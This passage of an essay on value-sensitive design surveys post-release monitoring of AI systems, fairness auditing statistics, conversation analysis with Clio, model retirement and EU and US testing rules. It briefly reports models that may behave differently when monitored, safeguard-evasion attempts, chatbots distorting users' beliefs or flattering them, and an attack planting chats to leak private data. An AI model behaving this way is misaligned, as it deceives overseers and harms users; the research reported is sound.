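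Some of van de Poel's examples are discoveries about a technology as much as changes in values. An older idea of privacy was spatial, as in having a room of one's own, and it became less prominent as people worried more about data. Google Glass made it relevant again. People who lived near wind turbines had presumably always cared about their health, but they learned more about what noise could do to it. Whether values or knowledge changed, a tester can't rely on an earlier pass to show that a system meets people's current concerns.

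However, a change in public opinion isn't always a good reason to change a requirement. If most taxpayers stopped minding that the tax tool burdened group B, the office would have no better reason to allow that burden than before. Someone has to judge whether opinion changed because people learned something or only because they got used to a wrong.

Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest three ways to prepare a design for such changes. Designers can make a product adaptable, so people can alter it later, as with software settings. They can make it flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can also adjust by hand. Or they can aim for value robustness, meaning the product would still be good enough if people ranked or understood the relevant values differently.

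To find a robust design, Van Der Weij and colleagues would score the options against several sets of values and choose the one with the best average. But the option with the best average can still score too low on one set. Suppose a health app scores 9 out of 10 for privacy as secrecy, 9 for privacy as control and 2 for privacy as contextual integrity, while a rival scores 6 on each. The first has the higher average, 6.7 against 6, but it would become unacceptable if people came to understand privacy as contextual integrity. Setting a minimum score for each understanding of privacy would better serve the aim of robustness.

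### Does design or use decide?

If so much depends on what happens after release, one might doubt that designers put values into systems at all. Most philosophers of technology now reject the strongest version of this doubt, the value-neutrality thesis, though Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, thinks it remains unclear whether talk of values in technology is more than a figure of speech. Miller illustrates the thesis with a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for someone who is starving, but which is itself neither good nor bad.

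In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that nobody can embed a value in code, which is a series of ones and zeros, though they don't think technology is neutral. In their view, values belong to people, who interpret them differently over time, and an AI system's effects come from the combination of code, people and organisations. They criticise van de Poel for leaving it unclear whether he thinks the values are in the code.

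Their main example is Lambrecht and Tucker's experiment with an advertisement for science and technology jobs on a social network. The advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network chose which advertisement to show through an auction based on advertisers' bids and how likely the user was to click. Other advertisers bid more to reach younger women, who are valuable customers, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. Nobody had written a preference for men into the code. An engineer who looked for the bias only in the code might not find it, and would overlook the advertisers whose bids helped produce it.

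Yet the design of the auction still made a difference. Suppose an advertiser has €600, and it costs €0.50 to show the advertisement to a man and €0.75 to show it to a woman. If the software spends half the money on each, 600 men and 400 women will see it. If the designers require equal numbers instead, the same €600 will show it to 480 men and 480 women. That is 40 fewer people in total, but men and women see it equally, even though the other advertisers haven't changed their bids.

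This is essentially van de Poel's reply. Design doesn't determine which values people realise in use, but it makes some of them more likely, either because people tend to use a product as its designers planned or because the product makes certain actions possible or easy. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects value neutrality but finds shortcomings in accounts based on designed properties, and prefers to focus on the actions an object makes possible. That approach suits the OpenClaw agent. Its developers didn't decide whether a particular user's files would be safe, but according to one user the default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address control the agent. A safer default would have protected people who never open the settings.

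Van de Poel's reply seems right about design, but Johnson and Verdicchio are right that code is only one place to look for a cause. Their criticism makes life-cycle testing more important, because if a system's effects depend on bids, habits and interpretations as well as code, they can change even when nobody touches the software. The disagreement matters most after a test has failed. A team that thinks bias is in the code will tend to look for a fix there, when the better remedy might be a new rule for advertisers or more time for officers to read a declaration.

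It can also be unclear when the design stage ended. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, discuss software that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It grew out of simpler systems for keeping patients' records, and no team chose its values at the beginning. In use, a doctor may believe the score instead of the patient, who then loses the chance to be heard about their own condition. De Reuver and colleagues, whose work Pozzi and Tacq discuss, would add a recurring inquiry to VSD's three kinds of investigation, to check whether a technology still serves its intended values and whether it raises new ones. For digital platforms, they give this task to the company that provides the platform.

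Pozzi and Tacq object that this is little help when the company doesn't do it. They point to Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. It adds workers' reviews to the site's pages so that others can decide whether a task is worth accepting. Workers had a say in the tool's design, and it gave them information the site had not provided. But it did not entitle them to a minimum wage, which they had no power to add from outside.

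## How are values monitored after release, and what should trigger a redesign?

Organisations have little agreed guidance on how to monitor an AI system after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners find difficult about it in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). In spring 2025 they held three workshops, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from industry, universities and elsewhere. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories.

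| Category | What monitoring checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Usage data don't reveal what users intend |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit the system | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
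| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Rules vary from place to place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Measures of benefit to people are new and little used |

Any of these categories can involve values. Privacy depends partly on security, and the tax tool's limit on the gap in wrongful flags comes under functionality because the office wrote it down as a requirement. Human factors and large-scale impacts relate to values most directly because they concern what a system does to people, and they are also especially hard to measure.

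Rao and colleagues list more gaps for human factors than for any other category. One reason is that logs record what people click and type, but not what they are thinking. A log might show that a tax officer opened the tool's explanation and confirmed the flag ten seconds later, but the officer may have stopped reading explanations months ago. Operators also often don't know who their users are, which matters because a flattering chatbot is more worrying if many of its users are children.

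Large-scale impacts are hard to measure because a harm can be spread so thinly that no individual can detect it. Suppose the tax tool wrongly flags 7.5% of honest filers in group B and 5% in group A. Of every 150 honest people it flags in group B, about 50 would not have been flagged at group A's rate. Nobody can tell which 50, so none of the 150 can show that the difference harmed them.

NIST AI 800-4 mostly records expert opinion. It is good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but doesn't show how often monitoring fails.

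### Tests, audits, complaints and surveys

The easiest way to monitor a system is to repeat a test it has already passed. The tax office can keep its original test declarations and run every new version of the tool on them. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a similar method for outside auditors, who need to see only a deployed classifier's outputs. They query it with cases from a fixed pool, one at a time, until they can tell whether it meets a stated tolerance. A fixed set of cases can reveal changes in the tool, but not changes in taxpayers' circumstances, such as a large rise in the number of people with second jobs.

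Random audits of current decisions can also catch changes in the people a system is judging. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) randomly audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which notes that the number has been falling and that there is pressure to cut it further. The IRS does far more ordinary audits, about 792,000 for 2014, but it selects those returns because they look risky. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) therefore relies on the random audits to train and evaluate its models. It counts the auditor's time as the cost of an audit and leaves out the cost to the taxpayer, which is a serious omission when the taxpayer was chosen at random.

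Complaints and incident reports can reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure. They are poor evidence of how common it is, because people have to notice the harm, know where to report it and think reporting it is worth the effort. If group B trusts the tax office less, its members may complain less even though the tool treats them worse. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

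Surveys can reach people who wouldn't complain, but one participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Following the same people over time is more informative. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells participants in its interview studies that it may compare their answers across studies and combine them with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Such a study could reveal that people are becoming more dependent on a chatbot, but only if they notice it themselves.

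Repeating a field study is expensive, but it is the best way to measure effects on people because it can include a comparison group. Each year, the tax office could withdraw the tool from a few randomly chosen offices for three months and compare how many honest people the offices inspect with and without it. Approval can also be slow. A NIST participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By then, the office may be using a different version of the tool.

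### Reading the values in 300,000 conversations

Every chatbot conversation is stored as text, a record that most earlier technologies didn't create. Researchers can't read these conversations freely because they are private, and there are too many to read anyway. Anthropic's Clio uses language models to analyze them instead. One model extracts the relevant features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations and discards small groups. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information, so researchers see only the results of this process.

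In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find out which values Claude expresses. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response depended on more than facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a response. If a user complained that their job didn't match their skills and Claude suggested ways to reshape the role, the language model might record "personal agency".

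This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the user wanted harmful or unethical content. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time.

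The rare values were the most useful for monitoring. "Dominance" and "amorality" each appeared in fewer than 0.2% of conversations, and Huang and colleagues traced such values to particular kinds of request. Some of these requests looked like attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, so the researchers alerted Anthropic's safety teams. A test written in advance could have missed these requests, because its designers would have had to think of them first.

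A single week of data can't reveal drift, so the company would need to repeat the analysis, preferably before and after each new model. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic gave one of them, the evaluation group METR, about 250,000 coding conversations from a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

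Such comparisons need care because the mix of conversations changes too. Suppose Claude mentions healthy boundaries in 30% of conversations about relationships and nowhere else. If those conversations fall from 10% of the total to 5%, the overall figure halves from 3% to 1.5%, even though Claude behaves as before. Researchers should therefore compare rates within each subject. Another weakness is that the model judging Claude's responses was also Claude, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to see helpfulness.

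The larger limitation is that tracking the values a chatbot expresses doesn't measure its effects on users. Claude could praise independent thinking in every reply to someone who no longer makes decisions without Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring effects by using the same tool to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe type was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared at that level in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

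Sharma and colleagues mostly measured this potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. In some transcripts, users returned to say they regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that monitored autonomy through complaints and satisfaction scores could therefore miss these problems.

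Among conversations that users had given feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models, the people who give feedback, or both may have changed.

### How long the tax office takes to notice

The tax office at least knows what to measure for its tool. Suppose an update raises the true gap in wrongful flags between groups A and B to 2.5 percentage points, above the limit of 2. The old test declarations don't show this because they include too few people with two jobs. The office also audits declarations at random, which gives it 2,000 confirmed honest filers in each group every month. The tool flagged 7.5% of these filers in group B and 5% in group A.

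| Months of pooled data | Honest filers per group | 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| 9 | 18,000 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

If the observed rates exactly match the true ones, the whole interval will be above the limit after about nine months. But the observed gap will be smaller than the true gap about half the time, so at nine months the office has an even chance of showing that the tool breaks its limit. For an 80% chance, it would need about 18 months.

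If the office did enough audits to include 6,000 honest filers per group each month, the wait would fall from nine months to three. But inspectors would examine more than 11,000 honest people a month whom the tool had left alone, which could easily be a greater burden than the fault itself. The IRS's programme is much smaller. Even if half of its 15,000 returns came from each group and every filer was honest, it would take well over two years to reach 18,000 per group.

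It is cheaper to use the inspections the office already does. If inspectors examine every flagged declaration, the office knows how many honest filers the tool flagged. It then needs random audits only to estimate how many unflagged filers are honest. Suppose each group has 20,000 honest filers a month and 5% of unflagged declarations are fraudulent. Randomly auditing 1,000 unflagged declarations per group would be just enough to put the whole interval above 2 points in the first month. This won't work if group B is much smaller, or if inspectors judge the two groups differently.

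The office could also act on weaker evidence. The table below shows the chance that the office stops the tool after six months under each of three rules, assuming the original 2,000 honest filers per group each month.

| Rule | True gap 2.5 (over the limit) | True gap 1.8 (just within it) | True gap 1.0 (well within it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the whole interval is above 2 | 36% | 0.4% | Almost nil |
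| Stop if the observed gap is above 2 | 95% | 26% | Almost nil |
| Stop unless the whole interval is below 2 | Almost certain | 90% | 8% |

Under the first rule, the faulty tool will probably stay in use. The third rule is the stricter one that suited the tool's first approval. Applied every six months, it makes approval expire unless new tests show that the tool still meets the limit. The rule is hard to pass with a gap of 1.8 points, but a developer who knows it has a reason to aim well below 2. The second rule would work as a signal to investigate sooner.

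Frequent checking also causes false alarms. Suppose the true gap is exactly 2 points, so the tool barely complies, and the office looks at each month's figures separately. Each month there is a 2.5% chance that the whole interval will lie above 2 by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%, in a year, and 78% in five years. Pooling the data slows this increase but doesn't stop it.

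Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. Adapted to the tax tool's limit, the sceptic starts with €1, and after each pair of audits, one from each group, the money is multiplied by:

1 + λ(b − a − 0.02)

Here b is 1 if the tool wrongly flagged the filer from group B and 0 if it didn't, a is the same for group A, and λ is the size of the bet, which the sceptic chooses in advance. If the true gap is 2 points or less, the sceptic can't expect to gain, and the chance that the €1 ever grows to €20 is at most 5%. The office can therefore check the total every day and raise the alarm if it reaches €20.

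With a true gap of 2.5 points and the best choice of λ, this would take about 28,000 pairs on average, or 14 months. It needs more data than the ordinary interval because it lets the office look at any time, while the ordinary interval is reliable only if the office decides beforehand when to look. Chugg and colleagues also show that their method still works if developers retrain the model during the audit.

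### From an alarm to a redesign

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to re-evaluate a system and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. There is no single answer to how often, but some events should trigger a new test regardless of the monitoring figures, such as a new version, a new group of users or a new power for the system to act.

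An alarm doesn't show what caused it, but the tax office can learn a lot by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same recent declarations.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The old version's gap is 1 point and the new version's is 2.5 | The update | Restore the old version, then repair and retest the new one |
| Both versions have a gap of 2.5 points | A change in the filers | Suspend the tool and redesign it, since the old version would be no better |
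| Flags are within the limit but inspections aren't | The officers' decisions | Change how officers review flags |
| Every measure passes, but people report a harm that no requirement covers | A missing value or norm | Return to value identification and write a new requirement |

The last finding matters most for VSD because the office would never discover it by monitoring against the existing requirements. The office should therefore have someone read the complaints as well as count them.

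The office should test a repaired tool on fresh data. It is more likely to raise an alarm in a month when chance makes the gap look larger than it is, so the next month's figure will tend to improve even without a repair. The office should also review the flags the faulty version already produced.

For the trial, it seemed sensible to let any supervisor pause the tool but to require an independent panel to approve a restart. The same arrangement would also suit the period after release, but the panel needs the power to order a redesign and money for the tests. If an outside company runs the tool, the contract must let the office keep an old version available, because otherwise there may be nothing to restore.

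The IRS has gone through much of this loop in practice. It doesn't collect data on race, and outsiders reported the racial disparity in its audits. The Tax Adviser's *Bias possible in IRS program for auditing refundable credit returns* describes a January 2023 study led by Stanford University, which found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as others. Among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits, which implies that they were about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

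FedScoop reports that the IRS later confirmed the findings. It also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some risk scores used to select returns varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001. The IRS changed its selection criteria and began monitoring whether the disparity had gone. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a May 2025 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models and was auditing fewer of these claims. But more than two years after the alarm was raised, the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity and had no results to show whether the redesign had worked.

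### What monitoring costs in privacy

To measure the gap between groups A and B, the tax office has to know who belongs to each. The office may have left ethnicity out of the tool to make it fair, but checking whether the tool is fair still requires data on ethnicity. A separate statistics agency could hold this data and give the office only the error rates for each group.

The office could instead guess each person's group from their name and address. This avoids collecting ethnicity directly, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. If the groups are the same size and one guess in five is wrong, the measured rate would be 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 7%, for group B and 5.5% for group A. The true gap of 2.5 points would look like 1.5, so the tool would pass.

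Analysing conversations can also expose private information, even when nobody reads them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add specially written chats to the data, could make the tool's summaries reveal that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

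Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside privacy audit for its 2026 pilot, and the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants chats, although giving more researchers access makes such an attack more likely. Nobody has shown that the attack would work on the live system, where it might require inserting a very large number of chats. Still, protecting privacy during monitoring is itself a design requirement, and a good test of it should assume a capable attacker.

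Stronger privacy also limits what monitoring can find. Clio discards small groups of conversations to protect the people in them, so it can miss a harm that affects only a few people. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single transcripts, although growing dependence on a chatbot would be easier to see over months. For the tax tool, the office could reasonably keep the flags, audit results and group data for as long as each test needs them, then delete everything but the totals.

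### Retiring a system people rely on

Retiring a system can harm people who have come to depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode, from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For a service with 100 million users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

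In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work, and 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Some people were grieving, while others objected mainly to having no say.

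The second withdrawal came with two weeks' notice, and protest peaked. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Both studies sampled a protest hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so neither study can show how most users felt, but both show which values a retirement plan might overlook.

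Users' strong attachment to a model isn't necessarily a reason to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. If GPT-4o's flattery made people dependent on it, OpenAI had a good reason to retire it, but also a reason to do so gradually, because the most dependent users had the most to lose from a sudden change.

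Before release, designers could write requirements for a system's retirement, as they do for its use. To respect users' autonomy, these could include a minimum notice period and a way for users to export their history. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a user's relationship with an old model over to a new one. Before the switch, the developer could also test the replacement on the tasks people used the old model for, and ask some of those people to judge the results.

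Any promise of continued access should specify the version. OpenAI said in January that nothing would change for developers who use its models through the API. But Wu reports that the version that matched ChatGPT's disappeared from the API on 17 February, leaving one from November 2024 as the most recent fixed version. Someone who switched to the API to keep using the model they knew from ChatGPT would have found an older one.

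Few people would miss the tax tool if it were retired, but a taxpayer may appeal against an inspection years later and need to know why the tool flagged them. The office should keep the retired version and the relevant records until the last appeal deadline has passed, even though deleting them sooner would better protect privacy. It can reduce the privacy risk by letting only the people who handle appeals see the records. The replacement would need its own evidence that it meets the 2-point limit, starting with results from silent running while the old tool is still in use.

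## What do laws and official guidance require?

So far the tax office has chosen its own tests, including the 2-point limit. Some governments now require testing and monitoring, but only for certain systems, and in Europe most of these requirements haven't taken effect yet.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed rules. Its main testing duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them and put them on the market or into service. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone systems used for sensitive work, such as screening job applicants. Others are built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

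Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The EU therefore amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The dates below come from the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

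| Part of the AI Act | Is it compulsory? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products |
| Regulatory sandboxes (Article 57) | Each country must have one, but companies needn't use it | Sandboxes must be running by 2 August 2027 |
| Real-world testing outside a sandbox (Articles 60 and 61) | The test is optional, but its conditions are binding | 2 August 2026 |
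| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice |

### Tests before release

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life cycle. The provider must identify the risks the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also evaluate further risks that appear in monitoring data after release. This process is close to the cycle Umbrello and van de Poel proposed for VSD, though it covers fewer values.

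Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. This should stop the provider from trying several metrics and reporting only the best result. But Article 9 doesn't set the metrics or thresholds, so a provider could choose a lenient threshold or a metric that hides a large difference between groups.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that any remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who makes that judgement. In practice, the provider will often make it. Among stand-alone systems, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces.

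The AI Act requires nothing at the mock-up stage. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act still doesn't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for real-world testing. Article 9 allows real-world testing but doesn't require it. A provider could therefore test eye-screening software on clear, stored photographs and learn only after release that clinics can't take photographs that clear, as happened in Thailand.

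### Tests on the public

A provider that does want a field test has two routes. In a regulatory sandbox, it develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities, who may supervise a trial in real conditions. Outside a sandbox, it can use Article 60, whose conditions appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the text. The main ones are:

- The national authority must approve a testing plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
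- The test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their data deleted.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger at once or else suspend or end the test.

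The Act's testing requirements resemble several of van de Poel's 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, but the Act relies on individual consent, which he considered a poor fit for such trials. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, participants must first be clearly told the test's aims, any inconvenience to them, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed.

Consent works badly when a system's decision about one person affects others. Suppose the rail operator that wants to screen job applicants tests its tool on 100 people competing for ten interviews, and 80 of them consent. If the tool moves some of the 80 up the list, some of the other 20 could miss out on an interview. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who take part in it, so the operator might not need consent from those 20, even though the test affects them. In VSD's terms, the Act protects participants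 much better than indirect stakeholders.

The time limit can also end a test before there is enough data for a clear result. Suppose a tool has the same error rates as the tax tool after its faulty update, so the true gap is 2.5 points and the allowed gap is 2. If the test adds 2,000 people from each group every month, the chance of showing that the tool exceeds the allowed gap is 36% after six months and 62% after a year. A provider who needs a clearer result would have to test in more places at once, which exposes more people but for a shorter time.

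Law enforcement agencies are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms the subjects and that the agency deletes the data afterwards. Silent running could meet the no-harm condition because nobody acts on the outputs, but a pilot in which officers stop people the system has flagged probably would not.

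The Omnibus extended Article 60 from stand-alone systems to those in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in other products, including cars, aircraft and machinery, under national rules. Countries must first notify the Commission of these rules, which must repeat most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but need not require that decisions be reversible. This omission is understandable because a lorry's failure to brake cannot be undone, but it makes the other safeguards more important.

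### Monitoring after release

Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to Umbrello and van de Poel's demand that systems be tested throughout their use. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can check that it still complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*).

The Omnibus delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the main duties, including Article 9. Articles 60, 61 and 72 are in other chapters, so by the wording of the final text they have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 72 seems to have little effect yet, because the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

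Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system released before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private recruiter could keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 indefinitely without it having to comply, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

This exemption doesn't suit AI, because a system can start to fail without any change in its design. The tax tool's gap grew from 1 point to 2.8 only because more people took second jobs. If the same happened to the old hiring tool, Article 72 wouldn't require the provider to notice. Repairing the tool might count as a significant change and make all the high-risk duties apply, which gives the provider a reason not to repair it. Laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply, but somebody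 would first have to discover the problem.

The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers must still have a plan, but the EU made the change so that they can fit it to their own organisation. That is sensible, because a hiring tool and a heart monitor need different measures. However, providers of stand-alone systems will have only three months between the guidance and the start of their main duties, and regulators will find it harder to compare plans that don't follow a common template.

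### Approving changes in advance

Under a 2022 US law, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

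For example, a company's plan might allow it to retrain its eye-screening software for two new cameras and release the update only if the software still detects at least 90% of serious cases on a fixed set of images. To make the software detect a second disease, the company would probably have to submit a new application.

Such a plan sets the test and the pass mark before anyone has a result to defend, but it covers only changes the maker has foreseen. OpenAI knew what it was changing in the GPT-4o update but had no release test for flattery, and a plan written by the same people could have had the same gap. A plan for updates also can't deal with a change in patients, because that isn't planned. Similarly, under the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning in use don't need another assessment for changes the provider specified at the first one.

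### Duties on federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

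Whether a tool like the tax office's is covered could depend on how officers use it. If they open an inspection whenever the tool flags someone, the flag is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If they read each declaration first, the agency could argue that the flag is not a principal basis, even if the officers almost always agree with it.

Under M-25-21, agencies should also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, which Article 9 doesn't require of providers. The memo's treatment of small trials also differs from the AI Act's. An agency can run a pilot without all of the minimum practices if it keeps the pilot small and short, tracks it centrally and lets people opt in where possible. This makes it easier to learn from a pilot, but participants may have less protection than people who encounter the finished system.

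### Voluntary schemes

NIST, whose report on monitoring found little agreed guidance, published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for planning tests, in August 2026. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts with its own objectives and builds a custom assessment in four stages. Like a decathlon, the assessment consists of several events, which produce data about what the organisation wants to measure. The tax office could combine a test on old declarations, a trial with officers and a survey of taxpayers.

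The framework can cover almost any value, and NIST intends it for measuring real-world impact. But it is voluntary and starts from the organisation's objectives. If the tax office's only objective is recovering money, it can hold a thorough TEVV-Athlon that never measures fairness. The office would first need something like VSD or IEEE 7000 to identify which values to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so details may change.

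Britain has two voluntary schemes in which regulators work with companies during testing. In AI Live Testing, the Financial Conduct Authority supports financial firms as they try out AI systems in real markets. The medicines and devices regulator runs the AI Airlock to find gaps in the rules for medical AI. Its pilot covered issues such as invented statements in a model's output, explanations that clinicians can use, and monitoring after release. Regulators can use such schemes to learn which tests are practical before making them compulsory. But companies that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average, so their results are weak evidence about the rest of the market.

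### Which values the rules leave out

The AI Act covers more values than a typical product-safety law because it protects fundamental rights, including privacy, human dignity and freedom from discrimination. Some public bodies and companies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on these rights before first using it. But the Act does not clearly cover many of the values that earlier studies uncovered. The Korean Christians' wish to find their own reasons for gratitude is not a recognised right against software, and a prayer app is very unlikely to be high-risk. The Thai patients' lost day of work was a large part of the burden the screening system placed on them, but it isn't clearly a risk to health, safety or rights.

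Article 9 also limits the risks to those the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If officers dismiss flags on one group more readily than on another, for example, the cause may be their workload or prejudices, which a provider can do little about.

Even the tax tool may be outside the high-risk rules. According to recital 59 of the original Act, systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings shouldn't count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The tool could still cause all the harm described in earlier sections, but the office might have no duty under the Act to test for it.

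The Omnibus does help an office that wants to test. A new Article 4a permits organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, and extends the permission beyond high-risk systems. The office must first establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be adequate. It must not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias, if not before. These conditions protect privacy but make repeated monitoring harder, since the office may have to collect the data again for the next check. They also seem to prevent it from giving an outside auditor the raw records. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

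A better law could require providers of systems with serious effects to ask the people affected what matters to them, publish the answers, and explain which ones they tested. Turning every value into a legal requirement would be a mistake. For example, a regulator can't sensibly set a pass mark for sincerity in prayer, and a law that tried would impose one group's understanding of it on everyone else.

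### Too heavy or too weak?

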